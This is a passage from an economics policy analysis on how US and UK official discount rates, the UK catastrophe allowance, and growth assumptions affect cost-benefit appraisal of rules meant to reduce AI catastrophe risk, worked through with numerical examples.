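Several instructions in the circular's section on uncertainty would have affected an analysis of AI risk, though OMB set no separate procedure for catastrophes. OMB told agencies not to leave out an effect merely because the estimate was highly uncertain, since even a rough estimate is often more accurate than assuming zero. For rules with effects of $1 billion or more a year, it wanted a formal probability distribution where feasible, and it suggested surveying experts to fill gaps in the data. It also recommended looking for "switch points",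 the values at which a rule's net benefit changes sign.

When the science was too uncertain to assign probabilities, agencies could describe several plausible scenarios without saying how likely each was. OMB considered worst-case figures of limited use by themselves, but it recognised that delay can be especially costly when a harm is irreversible.

OMB also doubted that willingness to pay is a reliable guide to extreme risks. People often misjudge small changes in the probability of rare and very costly events, and it is hard to ask them about dangers that have no precedent or that mostly threaten future generations. An AI catastrophe has all of these features. The same doubt applies to the VSL in the worked case, because the studies behind it concern familiar risks.

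A year earlier, Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) had proposed going further, with White House guidance specifically for catastrophic risks that agencies cannot quantify. The proposal borrowed from the rules for environmental impact statements and aimed to stop agencies from treating such risks as an afterthought.

The 2023 circular also treats the risk of catastrophe as a reason to discount. OMB noted that even a government that treats all generations equally may discount distant benefits if a sufficiently severe catastrophe might happen first, because people might not survive to enjoy them.

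### The repeal

The 2023 circular was in force only briefly. Febrizio and colleagues report that it applied to proposed rules and interim final rules from March 2024, and to other final rules from 1 January 2025. On 31 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14192, "Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation". Section 6(b) required OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the September 2003 version. Some accounts date the repeal to the signing of the order, but Febrizio and colleagues date OMB's rescission to February.

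The order left Circular A-94 in place, so agencies temporarily had different discount rates for regulation and spending, a mismatch Robinson noted at the time in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. On 8 April, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) ended the mismatch with *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, which revoked the 2023 version and restored the 1992 version, with its 7 percent rate. He kept the separate table of Treasury borrowing rates for leases and cost-effectiveness studies.

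In 2026, agencies use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent for regulatory analysis and 7 percent for most public investment. OMB updated the borrowing rates in March 2026 and they remain in effect through December, but they do not apply to regulatory analysis or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment (OMB, *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs*, 2026).

The repeal has also changed agencies' tools. The Environmental Protection Agency dropped the 2 percent rate from its guidance for COBRA, a program that estimates the health benefits of cleaner air, and removed a link to the 2023 circular, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

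The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) uses only the 7 percent discount rate when it records the costs and savings of rules under the executive order. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* counts a continuing cost of $200 million a year as $187 million if it begins in 2025 and $163 million if it begins in 2027. OIRA argues that the choice of rate is neutral here, because the costs of one rule may come before or after the savings from another. That argument does not apply to a safety rule's benefits, which usually arrive after its costs.

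Freeman and Groom note in their UK review that the restored US rates rest on data that end by 2003. The 3 percent rate is therefore calculated without the two decades of lower yields that lowered the average.

### Evidence and ethics in the two circulars

The difference between the 3 and 2 percent rates is empirical. Both are based on Treasury yields, and anyone who accepts that basis should prefer the newer data unless they have reason to think yields will return to their old level. Dropping the 7 percent rate was mainly a decision about economic method. Its merits depend on facts about displaced investment, which are hard to establish, and not on value choices.

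The 2003 circular lets agencies add a calculation at a lower discount rate for later generations. In 2023 OMB made a lower long-run rate the default, but it derived the falling schedule from the behaviour of interest rates rather than from an explicit ethical view about discounting future people's wellbeing. It acknowledged that future people cannot take part in decisions that affect them, and that some philosophers and economists reject any discounting of their wellbeing. Agencies could build a discount rate from an explicit view on that question, for example by using the Ramsey rule.

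The 2023 circular was more open to counting effects on foreigners and to giving more weight to poorer people. These ethical differences are clearer than any in the discount rate.

Both circulars also make the same ethical choice by using savers' bond returns to weigh effects on later generations, including deaths. The 100-year version of the worked case needs a discount rate just below 1 percent to pass, and neither circular's bond data supports a rate that low. An agency would have to defend such a rate on ethical grounds or by showing that the rule's benefits would be greatest in bad times.

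## The catastrophic-risk component of the UK discount rate

OMB mentioned catastrophe as a possible reason to discount but gave no number for it. The UK Treasury gave one in 2003, when it included one percentage point a year for catastrophe in its new discount rate. This component, written L, was still part of the 3.5 percent rate in the Treasury's February 2026 guidance. A 3 percent rate replaced the 3.5 percent rate in October 2026, but existing British analyses contain the old L, and analysts can make the same mistakes with the new rate.

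### What L adds to the rate

The February guidance adds L, an allowance for catastrophic risk, to the Ramsey rule, so the discount rate is r = δ + L + μg. HM Treasury calls the sum of δ and L "time preference", although only δ measures a preference.

The catastrophic-risk component, L, makes up less than a third of the standard discount rate but two-thirds of the 1.5 percent rate that British analysts use for effects on life and health, because that rate leaves out the growth term. Both rates fall after 30 years and again after 75. The tables reduce every component in the same proportion, which implies that L falls to about 0.86 percent and then to 0.71 percent.

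The table shows the worked case's $13 billion of avoided deaths discounted at the February rate for life and health, with and without L.

| Disaster in | Benefit with L | Benefit without L |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $11.2 billion | $12.4 billion |
| 30 years | $8.3 billion | $11.2 billion |
| 100 years | $3.6 billion | $8.4 billion |

The rule costs $5 billion, so it passes the cost-benefit test at ten and thirty years whether or not the discount rate includes L. At a hundred years, it passes only if L is excluded.

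### Where the 1 percent came from

The 2003 Green Book defined L as the likelihood of an event devastating enough to eliminate a policy's returns, or at least change them drastically and unpredictably. Its examples included major wars, natural disasters and new technology that makes a project obsolete.

The Treasury drew on four estimates of L. Three came from studies of individual mortality. For the fourth, the economist David Newbery estimated the perceived risk of the end of mankind.

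About 1 percent of the British population dies each year, which explains why the mortality studies produced a figure close to 1. But individual mortality is the wrong measure for a government. A person might reasonably discount next year's pleasures because she may not live to enjoy them, but a flood barrier continues to protect whoever lives behind it after one resident dies. Newbery's estimate at least concerns the right kind of event, but it is a perceived risk rather than an observed frequency, and it is hard to see what could confirm it.

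In 2018 the Treasury widened the definition of L to include a small premium for systemic risk, because the benefits of public projects tend to be larger when incomes are higher. L still covered obsolescence and natural disasters. In February 2026 the Treasury described L as an allowance for "unpredictable risks that are not normally included in appraisal", such as natural disasters unconnected with the project, plus the small premium. It no longer listed obsolescence as an example.

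L stayed at 1 percent throughout these changes. Adding a risk premium should have raised it, and removing obsolescence should have lowered it, unless the Treasury thought these parts were negligible or that something else had changed to offset them.

Two other passages in the February guidance make L harder to interpret. One describes the whole 1 percent as a probability, though part of it is a premium. The other allows different discount rates for overseas aid, partly because catastrophic risk varies from country to country. Human extinction would affect every country, so if L varies between countries, it cannot consist mainly of extinction risk.

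Freeman and Groom conclude in their 2026 review that L combines existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence "in unspecified quantities". With the systemic premium, one number covers four different things, so an analyst who wants to remove AI's share cannot tell how large it is.

### How a hazard becomes part of a discount rate

A hazard rate is the probability per year that an event occurs. Suppose that each year there is a chance h of a catastrophe that permanently ends all of a project's benefits. A benefit due in year t arrives only if no catastrophe happens before then. The probability of that is (1 − h)^t, or roughly e^(−ht). An analyst who discounts a benefit B at δ + μg and also multiplies it by its chance of arriving gets

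PV = B × e^(−(δ + μg)t) × e^(−ht) = B × e^(−(δ + μg + h)t)

Each percentage point of annual hazard therefore adds one percentage point to the discount rate.

As OMB noted, even a government that treats all generations equally can discount for catastrophic risk (L), and the Treasury's guidance separates this risk from pure time preference (δ). For appraisals covering more than fifty years, HM Treasury asked analysts to repeat the calculation without δ. This followed the argument in the 2006 Stern Review on climate change that pure time preference is not ethically defensible when a policy takes wealth irreversibly from future people. The second calculation starts at 3.0 percent instead of 3.5 percent and still includes L.

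The size of L is harder to defend. A constant hazard of 1 percent a year means a 26 percent chance of catastrophe within thirty years and a 63 percent chance within a century. Few people who work on public projects can believe that all their benefits will more likely than not vanish within a century. The Stern Review used a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, which implies a chance of about 10 percent over a century. Adding that to a δ of 0.5 percent gives a constant discount rate of 0.6 percent. At that rate, the 100-year benefit in the worked case is $7.1 billion, and the rule passes.

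Most of what L is meant to measure is empirical, although L looks like an ethical parameter because the Treasury grouped it with pure time preference. The size of a hazard is a question of fact, even though the evidence for extinction risks is poor and experts may never agree.

### Disasters that leave survivors

The hazard calculation assumes that the catastrophe leaves nobody to benefit. If people survive but are much poorer, an extra pound will be worth more to them than to people today, which lowers the discount rate.

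Suppose that each year there is a chance p of a disaster that permanently cuts consumption per person by a fraction b. An extra pound then does (1 − b)^(−μ) times as much good as it would have done without the disaster. Suppose also that only a fraction k of the project's benefits survives. Averaging over the years with and without a disaster gives an approximate discount rate of

r = δ + μg + p × [1 − k(1 − b)^(−μ)]

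where g is growth in years without a disaster and the analyst forecasts benefits on the assumption that none occurs. If the disaster ends the benefits altogether, k is zero and the extra term is simply p, as in the extinction case. If the benefits survive in full, the term is negative.

The next table applies this formula to a hypothetical disaster with a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, using Freeman and Groom's recommended μ of 1.25.

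| What the disaster does | Change in the discount rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ends humanity and every benefit | +1.0 |
| Cuts consumption by 28 percent and the project's benefits by a third | about 0 |
| Cuts consumption by 28 percent and leaves the benefits intact | −0.5 |
| Cuts consumption by half and leaves the benefits intact | −1.4 |
| Cuts consumption by 90 percent and leaves the benefits intact | −16.8 |

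The discount rate falls faster and faster as the survivors become poorer, but the adjustment jumps to a positive value when there are no survivors. The exact figure of −16.8 is unreliable because it assumes that the value of an extra pound keeps rising at the same steady proportion as people approach starvation, and British tax rates and life-satisfaction surveys provide little evidence about this. The direction of the adjustment is still clear, because people would survive most of the natural disasters in the Treasury's guidance. For projects that would still work afterwards, the possibility of such disasters should lower the rate, whereas L raises it.

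Freeman and Groom recommend a separate rare-disaster term of −0.5 percentage points and consider anything between −1 and 0 plausible. They explain it through precautionary saving. A household that fears losing its income saves, even if the loss is unlikely, because the money would be so valuable in bad times. A government that faces a small chance of a deep and lasting depression has the same reason to value future benefits more highly.

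The risk of an AI disaster could raise the discount rate, lower it or barely change it, depending on the disaster. A risk of extinction raises the rate because future benefits might never arrive. A collapse of power grids and financial systems could leave most people alive but far poorer, and that risk lowers the rate because extra consumption would be worth more to them. A disaster that killed 1 million of 340 million residents but left buildings and machinery standing might hardly change consumption per survivor, so it would have little effect on the rate, and the main harm would be the deaths themselves. An analyst therefore has to specify which of these disasters a policy prevents before adjusting the rate.

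### Counting the same hazard twice

Suppose a government expects benefits of £1 billion a year, with no fixed end. At a constant discount rate r, their present value is 1/r years of benefit. At 3.5 percent, this is 28.6 years, or £28.6 billion. HM Treasury's rules give nearly the same value, about 29.8 years, because they lower the rate over time but since 2018 have limited these calculations to 125 years.

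For simplicity, we treat all of L as the hazard of a catastrophe that would end the stream. Suppose an analyst estimates that AI has a 1 percent chance each year of causing such a catastrophe, and adds this risk to the appraisal. The effective rate rises to 4.5 percent, and the value of the stream drops to 22.2 years. If L already covers the same risk, the analyst has counted it twice.

The mistake also affects the value of safety policy. Suppose a measure permanently lowers the hazard by 0.1 percentage point.

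| | Hazard counted once | Hazard counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the stream without the measure | 28.6 years | 22.2 years |
| Value with the measure | 29.4 years | 22.7 years |
| Gain from the measure | 0.84 years | 0.51 years |

Double counting the hazard reduces the measured gain by about 40 percent. The policy works by making later benefits more likely to arrive, and double counting gives those benefits too little weight. An appraisal that explicitly includes AI risk can therefore undervalue the policies that would reduce it.

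Adding the AI hazard to L can be right. If L represented 1 percent a year of other dangers, and AI added another 1 percent, 4.5 percent would be the right rate. The February definition partly supports this reading, because it limits L to risks not normally included in an appraisal and gives the example of disasters unconnected with the project. Read literally, it excludes a risk from L as soon as an analyst includes that risk in the appraisal. But the Treasury set L at 1 percent long before anyone proposed a frontier AI rule, and Newbery's estimate concerned the end of mankind from any cause. If the total already included AI, an analyst has to subtract that part, and the guidance gives no figure for it.

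The worked case may contain the same mistake. Its rule cuts the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage point. If that is the reduction in probability as seen from today, it already accounts for the possibility that another catastrophe comes first. Discounting for L as well would count that possibility twice, and the right figure for the 100-year case would be closer to the $8.4 billion without L than to the $3.6 billion with it. If the 0.1 point is instead the reduction given that society has survived until year 100, the analyst does need a separate allowance for the chance that it has not, though not necessarily 1 percent a year.

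### Why a fixed L gives no credit for safety

The opposite mistake is to leave the AI hazard out of the appraisal on the assumption that L already covers it. The analyst then discounts the stream at 3.5 percent both with and without the safety measure, and gets a value of 28.6 years in each case. The measure appears to achieve nothing, although it actually adds 0.84 years of benefit.

No single official rate can avoid this problem, because using one means assuming that no policy can change the hazard. That assumption is reasonable for a bypass, which has no effect on the chance of nuclear war, but it fails for a rule meant to lower the chance of catastrophe. Replacing L with a better estimate, say 0.1 or 0.3 percent, would not help if analysts still used the same figure for the cases with and without the rule.

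In the worked case, a fixed L removes only part of the benefit, because an analyst still counts the 1,000 expected deaths that the rule prevents directly. The analyst leaves out that a safer future makes schools, railways and everything else the government is building more likely to deliver their benefits. That omission is small here, since a disaster that killed 0.3 percent of residents would probably not end those benefits, but for a measure that reduces the risk of extinction, the omitted effect is most of what matters.

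### Separating the hazard from the discount rate

To avoid both errors, an analyst can take the hazard out of the discount rate and enter it as a probability. With the February values, the rate without L is δ + μg, or 2.5 percent. The analyst then estimates the total hazard from all causes without the measure, h₀, and with it, h₁. For a constant stream of benefits B, the value of the measure is

B / (0.025 + h₁) − B / (0.025 + h₀)

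If h₀ is 1.0 percent and h₁ is 0.9 percent, the result is 0.84 years of benefit, the correct figure in the table above. Each half of the calculation includes the hazard once, and the halves differ because the policy changes the hazard.

The result depends on how dangerous the world already is. If the total hazard is 0.3 percent and the measure cuts it to 0.2 percent, the gain rises to 1.32 years. The reduction in risk is the same size, but the future is more valuable when other risks are lower. At a total hazard of 2 percent, the gain is 0.51 years, which is also the result an analyst would get by double-counting a 1 percent hazard.

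The value of the reduction also depends on how long it lasts. A permanent cut of 0.1 point is worth about ten months of benefit in the original example. The same cut for one year is worth 0.1 percent of 28.6 years, or about ten days. An analyst who divides a one-off reduction by the discount rate, as if it recurred every year, will overstate the benefit by a factor of about 30.

Real hazards are also unlikely to be constant. Suppose AI risk keeps the total hazard at 1 percent a year for thirty years, while developers learn to control the technology, and the hazard then falls to 0.1 percent a year. The chance of surviving to year 100 is 69 percent, compared with 37 percent if the hazard stays at 1 percent. No constant addition to the discount rate reproduces this pattern, so the analyst has to calculate the probability of surviving to each year and multiply that year's benefits by it.

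The February L also contains the small premium for systemic risk, so removing all of L removes that premium too. If the project's benefits rise and fall with national income, the analyst should add a premium back. The Treasury never said how much of the 1 percent this premium was, so the analyst would have to estimate it separately.

### What the 2026 review recommended

Freeman and Groom recommend separating the parts of the old L. They would drop individual mortality and move obsolescence into the forecast of a project's benefits, where an analyst can judge how soon that project will be out of date. AI rules could become outdated very soon, since a rule written for one generation of systems may not fit the next. The risk of economic disaster would become the −0.5 term, and L would become purely a premium for risk that moves with the whole economy.

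| Component | February 2026 guidance | Recommendation | Range the reviewers consider plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5 percent | 0.5 percent | 0 or 0.5 percent |
| Elasticity of marginal utility, μ | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Growth of consumption per person, g | 2.0 percent | 1.5 percent | 1 to 1.75 percent |
| Rare-disaster term | none | −0.5 points | −1 to 0 points |
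| Rate before L | 2.5 percent | 1.875 percent, set at 2 percent | |
| L | 1.0 point, for catastrophe and systemic risk | 1.0 point, as a risk premium | |
| Standard rate | 3.5 percent | 3.0 percent | |

The lower growth figure reflects recent British data and official forecasts. The formula gives 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875 percent. Freeman and Groom settle on 2 percent after comparing this result with their survey, the guidance of other governments, and the real yields on government bonds, which in June 2026 ranged from 1.7 percent at ten years to 2.2 percent at twenty and thirty.

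The reviewers' evidence for the premium is more scattered. A standard model that links risk to consumption gives a very low figure. Allowing for rare disasters raises it to between 0.3 and 0.5 percent, and the reviewers think their welfare framework can justify 0.5 percent. Their central estimate from financial markets is 1.9 percent. Survey answers were closer to 1 percent, and comparable foreign guidance mostly falls between 0 and 2 percent. They chose 1 percent, which is also the existing value of L.

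That choice is defensible, but the evidence doesn't require it. The reviewers could have chosen 0.5 within their own framework and arrived at a standard rate of 2.5 percent. At a flat 2.5 percent, a constant, perpetual stream of benefits is worth 40 times its annual value, compared with 33.3 times at 3 percent. The reviewers make a good case for having some premium. Governments once relied on a theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind, which holds that a state can ignore risk when it spreads that risk across many projects and taxpayers. But spreading doesn't remove a risk that hits all of them at once.

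A fixed premium would be badly wrong for programmes whose benefits come mainly in a disaster, and the review proposes a lower rate of 1.5 percent for them. For the largest projects and for effects more than 125 years away, it also recommends explicit welfare analysis, which compares people's wellbeing with and without a policy instead of applying a standard rate. A measure that noticeably changed the chance of human survival would be a strong candidate for this analysis.

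None of the components of the proposed 3 percent is an extinction hazard, so an analyst using this structure could add an explicit AI extinction scenario without counting extinction risk twice. But the −0.5 term already reflects scenarios with impoverished survivors in a general way. To model those directly, the analyst should first remove that term, which gives 2.375 percent before any premium, and then weight the benefits in each scenario by how poor people would be. The premium might also lead to double counting, since part of the case for it comes from rare disasters.

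Freeman and Groom would also drop the second calculation, which excludes pure time preference (δ). Analysts would instead publish the undiscounted benefits for each year, so that ministers could discuss fairness between generations separately. This would make a distant catastrophe easier to see in an appraisal, but readers who look only at the net present value would lose the one official figure that excludes δ.

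### The 3 percent rate

The Treasury announced a 3 percent headline discount rate on 4 September 2026, and Chancellor John Healey confirmed it in the Budget. Officials updated HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) on 28 October to reflect the new approach. That day the Treasury also added a 19-page formal response alongside the documents in HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026), according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026).

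The University of York (2026), Freeman's employer, reported that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Ministers also committed to reviewing the rate every five years.

The new headline figure of 3 percent is compatible with two meanings of L. In the reviewers' version, 2 percent is for waiting and L is a risk premium of 1 percent. But the old formula also gives 3 percent if growth alone falls from 2.0 to 1.5 percent: 0.5 + 1.0 + (1.0 × 1.5) = 3.0. L would then still be an allowance for catastrophe.

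An analyst assessing an AI safety rule should add an explicit extinction hazard to the 3 percent rate if L is a risk premium, but should first subtract L from the rate if it is still a catastrophe allowance. The distinction wouldn't matter for most roads and hospitals.

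## The growth rate built into official discount rates

Expected growth made up 2.0 of the 3.5 percentage points in the Treasury's February 2026 discount rate. The Treasury includes growth because richer people gain less from an extra pound. If consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year, it doubles in 35 years. With the Treasury's elasticity of 1, an extra pound then does half as much good as a pound today, before any discount for impatience or catastrophe.

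American discount rates contain no explicit growth forecast. OMB took them from market returns, so any expectation about growth is implicit in bond and share prices.

### From 2 percent to 1.5 percent

The Treasury's 2 percent growth rate matches the average yearly growth of British consumption per person between 1949 and 1999, according to Freeman and Groom. Growth has been much slower since then, and their long-run data show how much it can vary between eras.

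| Period | Growth of UK consumption per person, a year |
|---|---|
| 1876–1925 | 0.4 percent |
| 1926–1975 | 1.6 percent |
| 1976–2000 | 2.9 percent |
| 2001–2025 | 0.8 percent |
| 2016–2025 | 0.3 percent |

Freeman and Groom based their proposed 1.5 percent growth rate mainly on forecasts. They expect the whole economy to grow by about 1.75 percent a year over the next 30 years and subtract 0.25 percentage points for population growth. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official forecaster, expected GDP per person to grow by 1.4 percent a year for five years, 1.7 percent in the 2030s and 1.4 percent after that.

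Historical growth supports 1.5 percent less clearly, because the average depends on the starting year. Growth averaged 1.8 percent over the last 50 years and 0.8 percent over the last 25. Freeman and Groom point out that an average starting in 1988 gives 1.5 percent, but nobody would have chosen that year without knowing the result. Government officials in their survey wanted a lower figure. With μ at 1.25, each change of half a percentage point in growth changes the discount rate by about 0.6 points.

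### Growth of 10 or 30 percent

Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the growth rate of the whole economy, would make all these figures obsolete. The next table uses Freeman and Groom's values for δ and μ (0.5 percent and 1.25) but leaves out their adjustments for disasters and risk. It uses continuous compounding, as the Ramsey rule does.

| Growth a year | Discount rate | Consumption per person after 30 years | Value today of £1 million in 30 years |
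|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent | 2.4 percent | 1.6 times today's | £490,000 |
| 10 percent | 13 percent | 20 times today's | £20,000 |
| 30 percent | 38 percent | 8,100 times today's | £11 |

The last row is a calculation rather than a measurement. None of the evidence for μ covers people thousands of times richer than people today.

Conventional forecasts are far from the growth rates in the lower rows. Goldman Sachs, which Freeman and Groom cite, forecasts that total British growth will slow from 2.0 percent this decade to 1.2 percent in the 2070s. Economists who study AI disagree much more widely. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) describes a 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter, who infer from technology companies' spending on AI and from industry forecasts that expected GDP growth is high, though very uncertain. It also cites a 2020 argument by Acemoglu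 and Restrepo that widespread use of AI could slow growth. Caleb Maresca (2026) models a scenario in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but he assigns it no probability.

### Why average growth gives the wrong rate

An analyst who is unsure whether a boom will happen might average the possible growth rates and put the result into the Ramsey rule. With a 10 percent chance of permanent 10 percent growth and a 90 percent chance of 1.5 percent growth, the average is 2.35 percent, which gives a discount rate of 3.4 percent.

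That is too high. As with OMB's uncertain interest rates, the analyst needs to average the value of a future pound in each scenario. A benefit of £1 million in 30 years is worth £490,000 today without the boom and £20,000 with it. Weighted by their probabilities, these come to £443,000, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 2.7 percent. In symbols, the rate for year t is

r = δ − (1/t) × ln E[e^(−μgt)]

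where E is the average over the possible growth rates.

The boom has so little influence because, at most, it makes the benefit worthless in one case out of ten. However fast growth is in the boom, the 30-year discount rate cannot exceed 2.73 percent. Using the average instead sets no such limit, and would give a rate of 5.9 percent if growth in the boom were 30 percent.

In the worked example, the gap determines whether the rule's benefit exceeds its $5 billion cost. With the value of preventing a death held at $13 million, the 30-year benefit is $5.8 billion at the correct rate and $4.6 billion at the rate based on average growth.

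Freeman and Groom estimate that ordinary ups and downs in the economy lower the discount rate by only 0.16 points, even with μ at 2. As with interest rates, only lasting changes matter much, so they base their falling long-term rates on uncertainty about which growth regime Britain will be in. This takes 0.75 points off the rate for distant years. Their survey respondents worried mostly about growth slowing. A possible AI boom adds uncertainty about growth speeding up, but by the same arithmetic it raises long-term rates only slightly unless the boom is likely. If the odds of a boom were even, the 30-year rate would be about 4.5 percent.

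### Using one growth forecast throughout

Freeman and Groom noted that the Treasury's 2 percent growth assumption also differed from the growth rates some departments used to forecast benefits. A half-point difference causes a modest error, but an AI boom could make the error very large.

Some benefits rise in value with the economy, such as time saved by workers whose pay is rising. If the economy grows by 10 percent a year, a benefit of this kind worth £1 million at today's income will be worth £20 million in year 30. An analyst who discounts it at 2.4 percent, the rate for an economy growing by 1.5 percent, gets a present value of £9.9 million. At 13 percent, the rate for 10 percent growth, the present value is £410,000. The first figure is 24 times too high because the analyst has included the extra income from the boom without allowing for how little an extra pound would mean to people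 that rich.

The opposite mistake is to discount at 13 percent while forecasting benefits for an economy without a boom, which makes almost any measure with distant benefits look worthless. To avoid both errors, an analyst can multiply the benefits by the discount factor in each growth scenario, then average the results across scenarios. This method also accounts for any link between growth and the risk of disaster. If AI is most likely to cause a disaster in the same future in which it causes a boom, a safety rule brings most of its benefits in that future, and the analyst cannot apply the 2.7 percent average to them.

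Scheduled reviews won't solve this. Freeman and Groom recommend revising the rate early if growth forecasts or real gilt yields change substantially. But a one-in-ten chance of a boom might not change the central forecast, even though it matters when valuing a rule whose benefits depend on the boom.

### Whether bond yields reflect transformative AI

Bond markets might reveal how likely investors think a boom is. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or expect AI to kill them. When people save less, lenders can charge borrowers more, so real interest rates rise. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) pointed out that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or investors were badly underestimating its likelihood.

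*Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025) develops the argument. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, the 2026 version supports the growth half of the theory by showing that medium-term real interest rates are higher in countries where growth and expected growth are higher. Earlier studies found a weak or negative relationship, but they used shorter-term rates, different measures of inflation, or both.

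Bond yields show that investors are not confident of an imminent boom. If they were sure of 10 percent growth, the Ramsey rule would put real yields near 13 percent, but the real yield on 40-year British government bonds was 2.0 percent in June 2026. In March 2026, Halperin was still being asked in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

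But low yields are much weaker evidence about a one-in-ten chance. On the figures above, a 10 percent chance of a boom starting today raises the 30-year rate by only a third of a percentage point, and a 10 percent chance of extinction within 30 years raises it by about the same amount. Central bank purchases or pension rules could easily hide a change that small.

Andrews and Farboodi looked instead at how US government bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, moved their expected date for general AI earlier. The changes around the other 13 were smaller and statistically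 insignificant.

The simple theory predicts the opposite if those releases made a boom or extinction seem more likely. In Andrews and Farboodi's basic model, the average release would have lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by about 0.1 points. The second explanation is hard to believe because the yearly probability would have fallen by almost 3 points over 30 releases, so investors would need to have started with a very high probability unless other news kept raising it. Andrews and Farboodi also reject it as a complete explanation, because a change in the chance that money becomes worthless would affect ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally, but their prices moved relative to each other.

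Falling yields could also be consistent with faster growth. AI might enrich people who own shares while the households that buy safe bonds expect to consume less. In Maresca's model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises, the risk-free rate falls to near zero even though growth reaches 11 percent. Blockworks reports that an earlier forecast of his was 16 percent and that he describes the two papers as the ends of the theoretical range. AI might also improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. The statistical results are also somewhat fragile because they rest on only 30 events. Most hold with a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, but several lose significance with a 30-day window.

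Maresca's result matters for public discount rates too, because the Ramsey rule uses average consumption. If AI makes the average grow by 10 percent a year but most people's consumption grows by 1.5 percent, benefits to those people should be discounted at about 2.4 percent. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another doubt: economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings new goods that people badly want, such as cures for diseases, an extra pound may keep more of its value than the standard formula implies.

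### Richer people pay more to avoid death

The growth term reduces the value of future money, but a year of life doesn't become less valuable because people are richer. HM Treasury therefore left growth out of its February 2026 discount rate for effects on life and health, which was 1.5 percent instead of the standard 3.5 percent. British analysts measure these effects in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), and one QALY is a year in full health.

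In the worked case at 30 years, the benefit is $8.3 billion when discounted at 1.5 percent and $4.6 billion at 3.5 percent. The rule costs $5 billion, so it passes at the lower rate and fails at the higher one.

An analyst can get the same answer at the standard rate by letting the money value of health rise. If a year of life always brings the same wellbeing, v, its value in money is v divided by the wellbeing from one more pound, or v × c^μ, where c is consumption. As consumption grows at rate g, that value grows at μg, which cancels the growth term in the discount rate. With the February figures, the value grows by 2 percent a year. In the worked case, $13 million per death becomes $23.5 million after 30 years, and discounting at 3.5 percent then gives $8.4 billion. The $4.6 billion figure is inconsistent because it is based on people becoming 80 percent richer but no more willing to pay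 for their safety.

Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to abolish the separate discount rate for health and instead use health values that rise over time, so that every department discounts in the same way. They accept that the existing method isn't strictly wrong, but some of the experts they consulted were unsure whether the lower rate applied only to QALYs or also to health effects already expressed in money.

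If departments adopt the proposed single rate before anyone has worked out how fast health values should rise, they will undervalue future lives, as the experts forcefully warned. At the new 3 percent rate, the 30-year benefit in the worked case is $5.4 billion with a constant value per death and $9.7 billion if the value rises by 2 percent a year. Freeman and Groom suggest using about 2 percent until the Treasury has better estimates of how willingness to pay for health responds to income.

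That response matters far more with AI-driven growth. The table shows the effective discount rate on a future death, after allowing for the rise in its money value and excluding any risk premium.

| Growth a year | Value per death stays constant | Value rises in proportion to income | Value rises 1.25 percent for each 1 percent of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent | 2.4 percent | 0.9 percent | 0.5 percent |
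| 10 percent | 13 percent | 3 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 30 percent | 38 percent | 8 percent | 0.5 percent |

Suppose the rule in the worked case cuts the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, but only if the boom happens. Since the boom has a 10 percent chance, the rule still avoids 1,000 expected deaths. With a constant $13 million per death, the 30-year benefit is only $260 million. If the value per death rises in proportion to income, the benefit is $5.3 billion, and with the faster rise in the last column it is $11.2 billion. An analyst who raised the discount rate for AI growth but left the value per death unchanged would reject the rule because its costs were almost 20 times its benefits, and would get that result only because the victims would have been rich.

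*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar pattern for human extinction. In its model, a planner gives up more consumption to avoid extinction when AI makes the economy grow faster, because there is more to lose. The sacrifice can be large even when the long-run risk seems almost negligible, especially if the planner has a low rate of pure time preference.

### When a policy changes growth itself

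All of these calculations assume that a rule would not affect economic growth. But a rule could slow growth if it were strict enough to delay AI, or preserve growth if it prevented a disaster. In either case, no single growth rate fits both the world with the rule and the world without it.

Suppose a policy determines whether consumption per person, now £25,000, grows by 1.5 percent or 10 percent a year. By year 30 the average person would consume £39,000 in the first case and £502,000 in the second. The difference of £463,000 is worth £227,000 today at the discount rate for slow growth and £9,400 at the rate for fast growth. Both values are wrong, because the first would be right only if every extra pound went to someone consuming £39,000, and the second only if every extra pound went to someone already consuming £502,000. Comparing wellbeing at the two consumption levels directly, and discounting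 only by δ, gives about £36,000 when wellbeing is converted to pounds at the value of a small increase in consumption today.

Economists call such effects non-marginal. Freeman and Groom found that, with μ at 2, the standard formula overstates a benefit by more than 10 percent when the benefit exceeds 5.6 percent of future consumption. They think most government projects fall below this threshold. They calculate the threshold as £77 trillion a year for Britain's 45 million adults, but their inputs give £77 billion. An AI policy that raised growth from 1.5 to 10 percent would pass the threshold within a year.

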